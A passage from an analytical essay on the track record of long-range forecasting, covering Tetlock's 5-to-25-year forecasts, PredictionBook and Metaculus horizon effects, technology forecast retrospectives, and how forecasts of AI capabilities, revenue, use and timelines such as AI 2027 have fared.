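| Part of each year's deviation carries over to the next | 70% | 66% | 54% |
| Every change is permanent | 95% | 98% | 100% |

The model with independent years gave ranges that were too narrow, because bad years often come in a row. The model with permanent changes was nearly always right, but its ten-year ranges were typically more than six times as wide, too wide to be of much use. The middle model was well calibrated at ten years, and its ranges were only about 1.4 times as wide as the narrowest. The model with permanent changes worked best for interest rates and other variables whose changes tend to last.

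No model was well calibrated at 50 years, but that finding relies on very little data. Each series contains at most two 50-year periods that don't overlap, compared with ten periods of ten years. The models succeeded at ten years, with ranges wide enough to allow for wars and depressions because the data included some. But those ranges can't allow for a change unlike anything in the data.

### Tetlock's forecasts for 5, 10 and 25 years

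In *Expert Political Judgment*, a 2005 book by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, expert forecasts were less accurate at longer horizons, mostly three to five years, than at one or two years. Muehlhauser (2019) checked the scores for *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, a review for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. Accuracy had declined "toward" chance, but by less than Muehlhauser had expected from the way people describe the result. People who say that expert predictions become no better than chance after about five years usually have Tetlock's book in mind.

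Tetlock had also collected forecasts for 10 and 25 years ahead, and the last of those came due in 2022. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) scored them. Thirteen people in 1988 and 34 in 1997 had estimated how likely each of 21 candidates was to become a declared nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997, forecasters also judged 40 possible border changes and secessions. Some forecasters were experts on the subject, and the others were highly educated people from other fields.

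A raw Brier score is a poor way to compare these horizons, because more events happen in 25 years than in five. The score has three parts:

Brier score = calibration error + b(1 − b) − resolution,

where b is the share of events that happen, and resolution measures how well the forecasts separate those events from the rest. The 0.21 that Anna scored in the earlier example, by giving every event a 30% chance, was all b(1 − b), since she had no calibration error and no resolution. As b rises towards a half, that middle part grows, and scores get worse even if the forecasters are as skilled as before.

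Tetlock and colleagues compared the forecasters with a formula that gave every question the same probability, equal to the share of events that eventually happened. Nobody could have known that share in 1997, so the formula had an unfair advantage.

| Brier scores (lower is better) | 5 years | 10 years | 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| **New nuclear powers:** share that happened | 2% | 10% | 12% |
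| Formula | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Experts | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Other forecasters | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| **Border changes:** share that happened | 10% | 13% | 23% |
| Formula | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.17 |
| Experts | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Other forecasters | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |

Accuracy fell on both subjects as the horizon grew. On borders, the forecasters' scores were about a third better than the formula's at both five and ten years, but only about an eighth better at 25. Their forecasts therefore lost little information between five and ten years, but most of it by 25. The nuclear experts still scored twice as well as the formula at 25 years. Expertise made no difference on borders, perhaps because the causes of secession are less well understood than the technical steps to a bomb.

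Calibration did not steadily decline as the horizon grew. Border forecasts were on average 3 percentage points too low at five years, 1 point at ten and 3 points at 25. Nuclear forecasts were on average 2 points too high at five years, almost exactly right at ten and 6 points too high at 25. These figures measure only average bias. When Tetlock and colleagues pooled the three horizons, calibration error at all levels of probability was also tiny.

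The study shows that people can forecast some things ten years ahead, but it is weak evidence about how many. Tetlock deliberately chose subjects that change slowly. Only India, Pakistan and North Korea became declared nuclear powers, so the experts' success depends on three countries. The forecasters spent about a minute on each country and had to answer in steps of ten percentage points, and 65% of their answers were zero.

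### Why distant questions can look easier

Public forecasting websites provide far more forecasts, but the evidence from them is no better. In a 2021 analysis for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, Charles Dillon examined 47,548 predictions from PredictionBook, a site where hobbyists record the probabilities of events and later mark whether they happened. The last column of the table comes from straight lines that Dillon fitted to half of the data from users with at least 25 predictions.

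| Time until the outcome | Predictions | Brier score | How often events called 60% likely happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 year | 36,248 | 0.162 | 55% |
| 1–3 years | 7,081 | 0.162 | 44% |
| 3–5 years | 2,850 | 0.149 | 45% |
| Over 5 years | 1,369 | 0.140 | 41% |

The more distant forecasts on PredictionBook were more accurate but less well calibrated. This is possible because people ask different questions about the distant future. Many of the long-range questions were about unlikely events. A forecaster can score well on those by giving low probabilities, even if they should have been lower still.

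An invented example shows how easily such differences mislead. Forecasters estimate the probability that Switzerland will join the European Union within five years, and it doesn't join. Later they estimate the probability that the challenger will win a close election, and she wins. The table gives their probabilities, with Brier scores in brackets.

| | Five years before | One year before | One month before |
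|---|---|---|---|
| Switzerland joins | 10% (0.010) | 2% (0.0004) | 1% (0.0001) |
| Challenger wins | Not yet asked | 50% (0.250) | 80% (0.040) |
| Average score | 0.010 | 0.125 | 0.020 |

On each question, the forecasts improve as the outcome gets closer. But averaged across questions, forecasts made five years ahead look twelve times as accurate as those made one year ahead, because nobody asked the hard question until a year before the election. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox.

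In *Range and Forecasting Accuracy*, the pseudonymous writer niplav found signs that forecasts get worse as the horizon grows, using data from PredictionBook and Metaculus, which has stricter rules for judging outcomes. On both sites, later forecasts on the same question were generally more accurate than earlier ones. Across all forecasts, however, the correlation between Brier score and the time from forecast to outcome was almost zero, at 0.02 on Metaculus and −0.02 on PredictionBook.

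The data can't show how fast accuracy declines. If the average trend within questions continued in a straight line, forecasts more than a year ahead would have Brier scores worse than the worst possible score. niplav also tried to estimate when forecasts become no better than giving everything a 50% chance. The estimate for Metaculus was 3.6 years with one type of curve and 75 days with another. For PredictionBook, it was either 18 years or less than a day, depending on the curve.

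Questions that resolve early cause another problem. Suppose forecasters give each of 100 events a 40% chance of happening within five years, and they are perfectly calibrated. Eight events happen each year, and the other 60 don't happen by the deadline. Questions can't resolve as "no" before the deadline, so after two years the only resolved questions are the 16 whose events happened. Judged on those 16, the forecasters look much too cautious.

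Even an analyst who waits for the deadline will get misleading results if they sort the questions by how long they took to resolve. In the fourth and fifth years, 16 events happen and 60 questions resolve as "no". Only 21% of the events in that group happen, so the same forecasters seem to have given probabilities that were much too high.

Dillon and niplav both measured the horizon up to the date a question resolved. This may explain part of Dillon's finding that distant events happened less often than people predicted. It probably doesn't explain all of it, because many questions, such as those about elections, have a fixed date and can't resolve early. Dillon suggests that people are also reluctant to give a plausible event a very low probability when it has years to happen. On Metaculus, the combined forecasts were well calibrated for outcomes less than a year away, but there too, more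 distant events happened less often than forecast.

The best remedy is to ask the same questions over several fixed periods and wait for every period to end, as Tetlock did. A Metaculus tournament has asked identical questions for 1, 3, 10, 30 and 100 years ahead, but its ten-year questions won't resolve until the 2030s. *The promises and pitfalls of long term forecasting* describes the distant forecasts in one long-range tournament as more like opinion polls than predictions, though this was an impression from early results rather than a measurement of accuracy.

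### Forecasts of technology

Forecasts of new technologies are more relevant to AI, but most old ones are hard to score. Muehlhauser searched for the track record of forecasts made at least ten years ahead and concluded that people could learn little from it. For instance, a 1964 study predicted that "reliable" weather forecasts would be in use between 1972 and 1988, without defining "reliable". Forecasters also rarely stated probabilities, so nobody can calculate their calibration. Without a simple baseline forecast for comparison, a good record may mean only that the questions were easy.

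*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) tested whether nine features of a forecast predicted its accuracy. Only the method and the horizon had a statistically significant effect. Shorter-range forecasts were more accurate than longer-range ones, and quantitative methods were more accurate than qualitative ones. Experts were best at predicting whether an event would happen, and quantitative methods were best at predicting its timing.

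Forecasters were as likely to predict a technology's arrival too late as too early. This is evidence against the common rules of thumb that new technology always takes longer than people expect and that experts always underestimate it. Forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than the rest, but the data don't show why.

Open Philanthropy commissioned a follow-up on forecasts for at least ten years ahead. *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018) took its forecasts from 16 reports published between 1964 and 2000, which covered population, energy and the economy as well as technology. Among the 423 forecasts it analysed, those for more than 20 years ahead were as accurate as those for ten years ahead.

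This seems to contradict the earlier study because Mullins gave distant forecasts a larger margin. Unless a forecast stated its own range, Mullins counted it as a success if its timing was off by no more than 30% of the forecast period. A ten-year forecast could therefore be off by three years and a thirty-year forecast by nine. Equal success rates then mean that timing errors grew roughly in proportion to the horizon. The forecasts became less precise, but a range that widened with the horizon stayed about as reliable. If the same proportion held for shorter periods, a five-year forecast would need a margin of about a year and a half on either side.

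Mullins found that forecasts of the economy were less accurate than those in any other field, and that forecasts based on trends did better than those based on expert opinion. Every method beat an uninformed guess, but Muehlhauser did not find the study's model of such a guess convincing. Mullins could not verify about 40% of the usable forecasts, and these may have had a different success rate.

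### Forecasting three to five years ahead

Few scored forecasts cover exactly three to five years. Even Dillon's 2,850 predictions provide less evidence than their number implies, because predictions made at the same time can all go wrong for the same reason. Dillon expects, for example, that the pandemic affected predictions made in 2015 on many different topics. The available evidence shows no sign of a sudden collapse in accuracy at five years. On Tetlock's slow-moving subjects, people did about as well relative to the formula at ten years as at five.

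The choice of forecaster may matter more than the horizon. On PredictionBook, people who made a single prediction had an average Brier score of 0.245, hardly better than the 0.25 they would have got by answering 50%. Users with more than 100 predictions averaged 0.153. That gap is about four times the largest gap between horizons, though experienced users may also have chosen easier questions. Averaging several people's forecasts also improves accuracy, and in Tetlock's data it helped most with 25-year forecasts.

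A forecaster also has to adjust probabilities for time. If an event has a constant chance f of happening in each period, its chance of happening at least once in n periods is

1 − (1 − f)^n.

An event with a 20% chance in five years therefore has a 36% chance in ten years and a 67% chance in 25. Tetlock's forecasters generally raised their probabilities by less than this as the period grew. PredictionBook users, by contrast, gave distant events too high a probability. A forecaster can avoid both mistakes by starting from how often similar events have happened in a year and then applying the formula.

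None of these methods helps much with an event that has never happened. The nuclear experts in Tetlock's study put the chance of nuclear war within ten years at 5%, while the other forecasters put it at 13%. The experts scored better because there was no war. Tetlock and colleagues calculated that if war had broken out, the experts would have scored worse, at 0.85 against 0.73 for the others (lower is better). A good record from a period without upheaval is therefore weak evidence that a forecaster is right to dismiss the possibility of upheaval.

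Forecasts of productivity in 2031 have the same weakness. Past variation in growth can give a well-calibrated range for the next five years if the economy keeps behaving as it has. People who expect AI to cause explosive growth think the economy will behave differently, and the record of ordinary economic forecasts can't show how likely they are to be right.

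## How forecasts of AI have fared

In the AI forecasts that have resolved so far, forecasters mostly underestimated what AI can do, and they also underestimated its revenue and how much people use it. The forecasts that proved too bold mostly concerned AI taking over people's work. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* quotes Patel's observation that models become more impressive as fast as people with short timelines predict, but more useful only as fast as people with long timelines predict. Because revenue and use also beat forecasts, this observation doesn't justify marking down every forecast of AI's effects.

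### What AI can do

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament put 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics to 169 superforecasters and subject experts. The forecasts of explosive growth before 2100, described earlier, come from the same tournament. By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had resolved. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to four results that AI systems later achieved.

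| Result by mid-2025 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups underestimated all four results, superforecasters by much more. But better language models produced all four, so they amount to one or two surprises rather than four.

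The participants were too optimistic about two climate technologies, so they were not pessimistic about technology in general. The median superforecaster predicted that machines would capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the median expert predicted 0.60 million, but the machines captured only 0.01 million. Both groups also expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to be much cheaper than it was. They underestimated progress in software and overestimated progress in technologies that require industrial plants, though two such technologies are a very small sample.

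Across all 38 questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Individuals in both groups did far better than educated members of the public, but they did not beat a formula that assumed nothing would change or one that extended the current trend. These formulas did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events or slow-moving quantities. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but it did not beat the formula that extended the trend.

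The institute also compared people's accuracy on short-run questions with their estimates of the risk of catastrophe by 2100, and found that every correlation was close to zero. A good record on near-term questions is therefore not yet a reason to trust someone's long-range views. However, the test may be too weak to detect a real relationship. If luck accounted for 90% of the variation in accuracy on 38 questions, and true skill had a correlation of 0.4 with estimates of risk, the measured correlation would be only 0.4 × √0.1, or about 0.13, which is hard to tell from zero with 169 people.

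### The Millennium Prize forecast

The same institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which asks experts new questions every month. In August and September 2025 it asked how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium Prize problem. The median expert gave this a 10% chance by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040 (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025). OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes proof a year later.

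Other forecasts were further off. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers whose median forecast for such a result was about 2054. Todd, who belongs to the panel, had given it a 7% chance by the end of 2027. On Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024), the median forecast three months before the proof was December 2035. Only 17 people had answered, and the question is stricter, requiring the AI to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the proof.

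One surprise can't show that the panel is badly calibrated, but its forecasts have been too low on other questions about ability. In late 2025 the median expert expected the best model to solve 14% of the hard problems on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. That was five problems out of 15, and earlier models had solved three between them, so the jump was smaller than it sounds.

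In April and May 2026, the panel's median expert predicted that by the end of the year the best model would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. One model reached 3.1 hours at the same success rate before the survey closed.

Todd attributes some of his low forecasts to a mistake about S curves. Near the bottom of the curve, a rise in a test score from 2% to 4% is as large a step as a later rise from 10% to 20%. A forecaster who expects the score to rise by the same number of percentage points each year will therefore guess too low until it approaches its ceiling. Todd also forecast a pace halfway between the older, slower trend and the faster one that began in 2024, but progress continued at the faster pace.

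Some forecasts have been about right rather than too low. A 2016 survey asked 352 AI researchers when AI would reach 32 milestones, and about six years later Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* judged their overall record "just right". The research group AI Digest also got good forecasts of 2025 test scores from a survey of 421 people. Its *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* says the survey was open from November 30, 2024 to January 20, 2025.

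| Question for the end of 2025 | Value when the survey opened | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research problems, human expert = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (security contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
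| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's main problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

These respondents had advantages over the people in the 2022 tournament. They looked one year ahead instead of three, and during the survey OpenAI announced a model that raised the FrontierMath score to 24%. They were also unusually optimistic about AI. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. But those who expected this by 2030 were no more accurate at forecasting the test scores than those who expected it later.

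### Revenue and use

The respondents who predicted test scores so well underestimated revenue by almost half. Part of the error came from the survey's starting figure of $4.7 billion, which included an OpenAI number from August 2024. The three companies' revenue at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. The median respondent expected 3.4-fold growth, which would have produced a forecast of about $22 billion from the correct starting figure. In proportional terms, the old data therefore explain nearly half of the error, and expecting too little growth explains the rest.

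One respondent reports the same pattern on the blog Planned Obsolescence. These forecasts were somewhat too high on test scores and much too low on revenue, the reverse of what people usually assume about AI enthusiasts. Superforecasters later expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, and Todd notes that the companies reached $100 billion by July. Todd's forecast for the leading companies, $225 billion by the end of the year, will probably be too high.

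Forecasters also underestimated how much people would use AI at work. The expert panel's median forecast was that generative AI would assist 4% of American working hours in 2025, the same share as in late 2024. The actual share reached 5.7%. But the panel overestimated the political reaction, since few Americans named technology as the country's main problem.

Most forecasters in Todd's comparison correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now. This took less skill than it might seem, because GDP and employment change slowly, which makes a forecast of no change the easiest to get right.

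### Predictions that AI would take over people's work

In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, because AI would read scans better than they do within five years, or perhaps ten. Ten years have now passed, and hospitals still train and hire radiologists. Hinton has since said that he meant only the analysis of images, and that he was wrong about the timing but not the direction. AI has made progress at that task, as the large mammography trial described earlier showed. But Hinton drew a conclusion about a whole profession from a forecast about one task, and radiologists also decide which scans a patient needs, discuss results with other doctors and answer for mistakes.

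Forecasts for driverless cars have been too optimistic, some by much more than others. In 2012 Google's co-founder Sergey Brin promised that ordinary people would be able to use them within five years, but in Phoenix it took eight. In 2019 Elon Musk predicted that Tesla would have a million robotaxis on the road the following year, but it had none. Forecasters on the expert panel now seem more careful. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, one compares AI to a battery that charges faster than it discharges. He expects driverless cars to have less than 7% of the ride-hailing market by 2027, because companies have to work through cities and regulations one at a time.

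Amodei said in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months. *2025 in AI predictions*, a list of graded forecasts, marks this false "in the relevant sense" for September 2025, adding that the number of lines is not a relevant measure. Amodei did not specify whose code he meant. By August 2026, more than 90% of Anthropic's own AI development work involved at least close collaboration with AI. The forecast therefore looks merely premature for AI companies, though it was much further off for the world's programmers as a whole. Todd suggests a rule of thumb that what AI company leaders promise in six months tends to take six to 18 months.

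The same list includes a social media user's prediction that an AI agent called Manus would replace half of all white-collar jobs after six more months of improvement. It also includes a correct forecast by the AI critic Gary Marcus that no system would complete more than four of a set of difficult tasks by the end of 2025.

These examples are a biased sample, because people remember confident forecasts that failed and rarely repeat modest ones that came true. Annual collections of forecasts reduce the bias, since the forecasters have to grade everything they predicted. The State of AI Report, for example, predicted in 2025 that a Chinese laboratory would take first place on a major leaderboard within a year, and one did in July 2026. The report gave only partial credit to its prediction that opposition to data centres would sway American elections, because the opposition had become a campaign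 issue but the November vote had not yet taken place.

### How much the resolved forecasts can support

The table collects the forecasts of AI's effects described so far that have clear outcomes.

| Subject | Years ahead | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | 5–10 | No need to train more | Hospitals still train them |
| Driverless cars for the public | 5 | Available by 2017 | Available in one city in 2020 |
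| Tesla robotaxis | About 1 | A million in 2020 | None |
| Code written by AI | 0.5 | 90% | Lower |
| Revenue of three AI companies | 1 | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2026 | 1–2 | $90 billion | $100 billion by July |
| US working hours with AI, 2025 | Under 1 | 4% | 5.7% |
| Americans who call technology the main problem | 1 | 2% | 0.6% |
| GDP and employment | 1–2 | No large effect | No large effect |

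Errors went in both directions, so discounting every forecast for hype would not correct them. A better guide is what has to change for a forecast to come true. Forecasters underestimated revenue and use, which grow when individual people and firms decide to buy or try something. The forecasts that were too high required AI to handle nearly all of a job, or a whole fleet of vehicles to operate safely around the public. This pattern fits both Patel's argument about missing abilities and Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about slow institutions.

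Nine forecasts is a very small sample, and they are not independent, since two concern much the same companies' revenue and two concern driverless cars. Only Hinton and Brin looked as far ahead as five years, and none of the nine forecasts included a figure for productivity. The evidence therefore supports trusting a one-year forecast of AI revenue or use to within about a factor of two, but provides almost no basis for judging a five-year forecast of AI's effect on output.

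Errors of this kind can grow quickly. If a typical forecast of revenue growth is wrong by a factor of 1.9 in one year, and each year's error is independent of the last, the typical error after five years is a factor of about 4. If the errors are all in the same direction, the five-year error is a factor of about 25.

### Grading "AI 2027"

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described a detailed scenario in which AI advances to superintelligence during 2027. They considered 2027 the most likely single year, but their median dates were later. *Introducing AI 2027*, a post by one of the co-authors on Astral Codex Ten, suggests treating the scenario as an 80th-percentile case, meaning that AI would advance more slowly in about four out of five possible futures.

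*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) estimated that measurable progress had gone at 65% of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario. At that rate, a development the scenario placed 13 months after publication would take 20 months. By August, with more data and a slightly different method, the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, had raised its estimate to between 70% and 90%. The group itself considered the scenario fast, so this is a good result.

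Results for individual predictions varied widely around the average. Scores on SWE-bench Verified reached 74.5% by mid-2025, compared with the 85% the scenario predicted. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the forecast at the end of 2025, and by September 2026 Anthropic was earning about $65 billion a year, compared with the $38 billion predicted for the largest AI company. The biggest error in August was about public opinion, because people had reacted less than expected. The scenario also predicted that China's government would merge the country's AI projects by mid-2026, which had not happened.

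Most of the scenario depends on AI speeding up AI research, which its authors found harder to measure than anything else. Their February estimate, according to Second Thoughts, was that the speed-up was only 17% of what the scenario had predicted for that point. Nine months later, after METR's study of Anthropic, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) calculated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which put reality five months ahead of the scenario. The speed-up has probably grown a lot since February, but part of the change must come from measuring it differently.

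### What the revised dates imply about calibration

The group has also changed its own dates several times. The table shows median dates for two milestones. An "automated coder" is AI so good that a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write code. A "superhuman AI researcher" is a more demanding milestone, defined as AI that a company would rather keep than the world's best human researchers working without AI.

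| Forecast made in | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead attributed the April revision mainly to faster progress in programming agents (*Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). In November, Lifland and colleagues gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

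Large revisions are consistent with good calibration, because forecasters should change their minds when they get strong evidence, but calibration limits how often they can happen. If a calibrated forecaster gives many events a 10% chance, at most one in five of these can later rise to 50%. Half of the events that reach 50% will happen, so if more than one in five reached it, more than 10% of all the events would happen.

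Calibrated forecasters can't know which way their next revision will go. Anyone who expects to shorten their timeline next month already has a reason to shorten it today. Kokotajlo's record is consistent with this so far, since his dates moved later during 2025 and earlier during 2026. The press covered the first change, though the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* says those articles contained substantial errors.

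The November revision is more worrying. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the group's model put the chance of a speed-up of 1.7 times or more by November at under 4%. Such surprises should be rare if the model is calibrated, and this one concerned the model's central quantity. METR's estimate is uncertain, so the true surprise may be smaller. But in August Kokotajlo had become slightly more confident because three ways of extending current trends led to similar dates. He had guessed the inputs for all three himself, so their agreement was weaker evidence than it seemed.

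Lifland's median moved by about three years in seven months, and the later forecast was for a harder milestone. Such a date will probably move by years again, in either direction, which matters to anyone planning around it. Since August the group has forecast only what would happen if AI advances as fast as is technically feasible, so if governments deliberately slow it down in 2027, nobody will be able to score these forecasts.

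### Open forecasts for 2030

The expert panel's forecasts for 2030 cover AI's effects as well as its abilities. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) gives the medians for working hours, electricity and companionship, and the panel's late-2025 survey gives the other medians.

| | Starting value | Median expert's forecast for 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| US working hours with generative AI | About 4% | 18% |
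| AI's share of US electricity | About 1% | 7% |
| US adults who use AI for companionship every day | About 6% | 15% |
| Capacity of the world's largest data centres | 36 gigawatts | 92 gigawatts |
| Value of top AI companies per employee | $14 million | $20 million |

The forecast for working hours is the most useful one for judging diffusion. The panel also predicted 8% for 2027. Actual use was above the forecast in 2025 and reached 6.3% in the second quarter of 2026. If it continues along the logistic curve of the past two years, it will reach about 9% at the end of 2027 and 18% at the end of 2030. The panel's 2030 forecast matches this trend almost exactly. The median on Manifold's *Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2030?*, a small play-money market, is a little higher, between 20% and 25%.

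The panel also expects little change in junior hiring. In the median forecast, people with up to a year of experience will still make up about 7% of new hires at the 15 largest technology companies, compared with 15% in 2019 and 2023.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published in June 2026, reports the panel's first revision of an earlier answer. Participants forecast AI's impact by 2040 on a scale where 7 is the technology of a decade, 8 the technology of a century and 9 the technology of a millennium. Over nine months, the average forecast rose from 7.86 to 8.06 among experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 among superforecasters. The changes were small, and three-quarters of the participants stayed within one point of their earlier answer.

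In 2022, superforecasters expected slower AI progress than experts did, but they now expect faster progress on some questions. For example, they expect AI to complete eight-hour software tasks reliably by 2028, while experts expect it by 2030.

Both groups still expect artificial general intelligence much later than the AI Futures Project does. The panel defines it as AI that beats nine out of ten professionals at almost all office work, for no more than five times the cost. The median expert gives an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree such AI exists before 2100. If that happens, their median date is 2050, which implies about a 40% chance by then. Lifland and colleagues put the chance of something at least as capable before 2028 at 35–65%. The panel answered before METR's report, but most of the gap between the forecasts already existed.

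AI Digest repeated its survey for 2026. Its questions on AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* cover test scores, revenue and public opinion, and resolve at the end of December. The next group of questions from the 2022 tournament resolves in 2030. It includes the share of people in rich countries who are working or looking for work, and the share of American GDP that comes from software and information services. These forecasts, made eight years in advance, will be the first large scored set to include the kind of economic change AI might cause.
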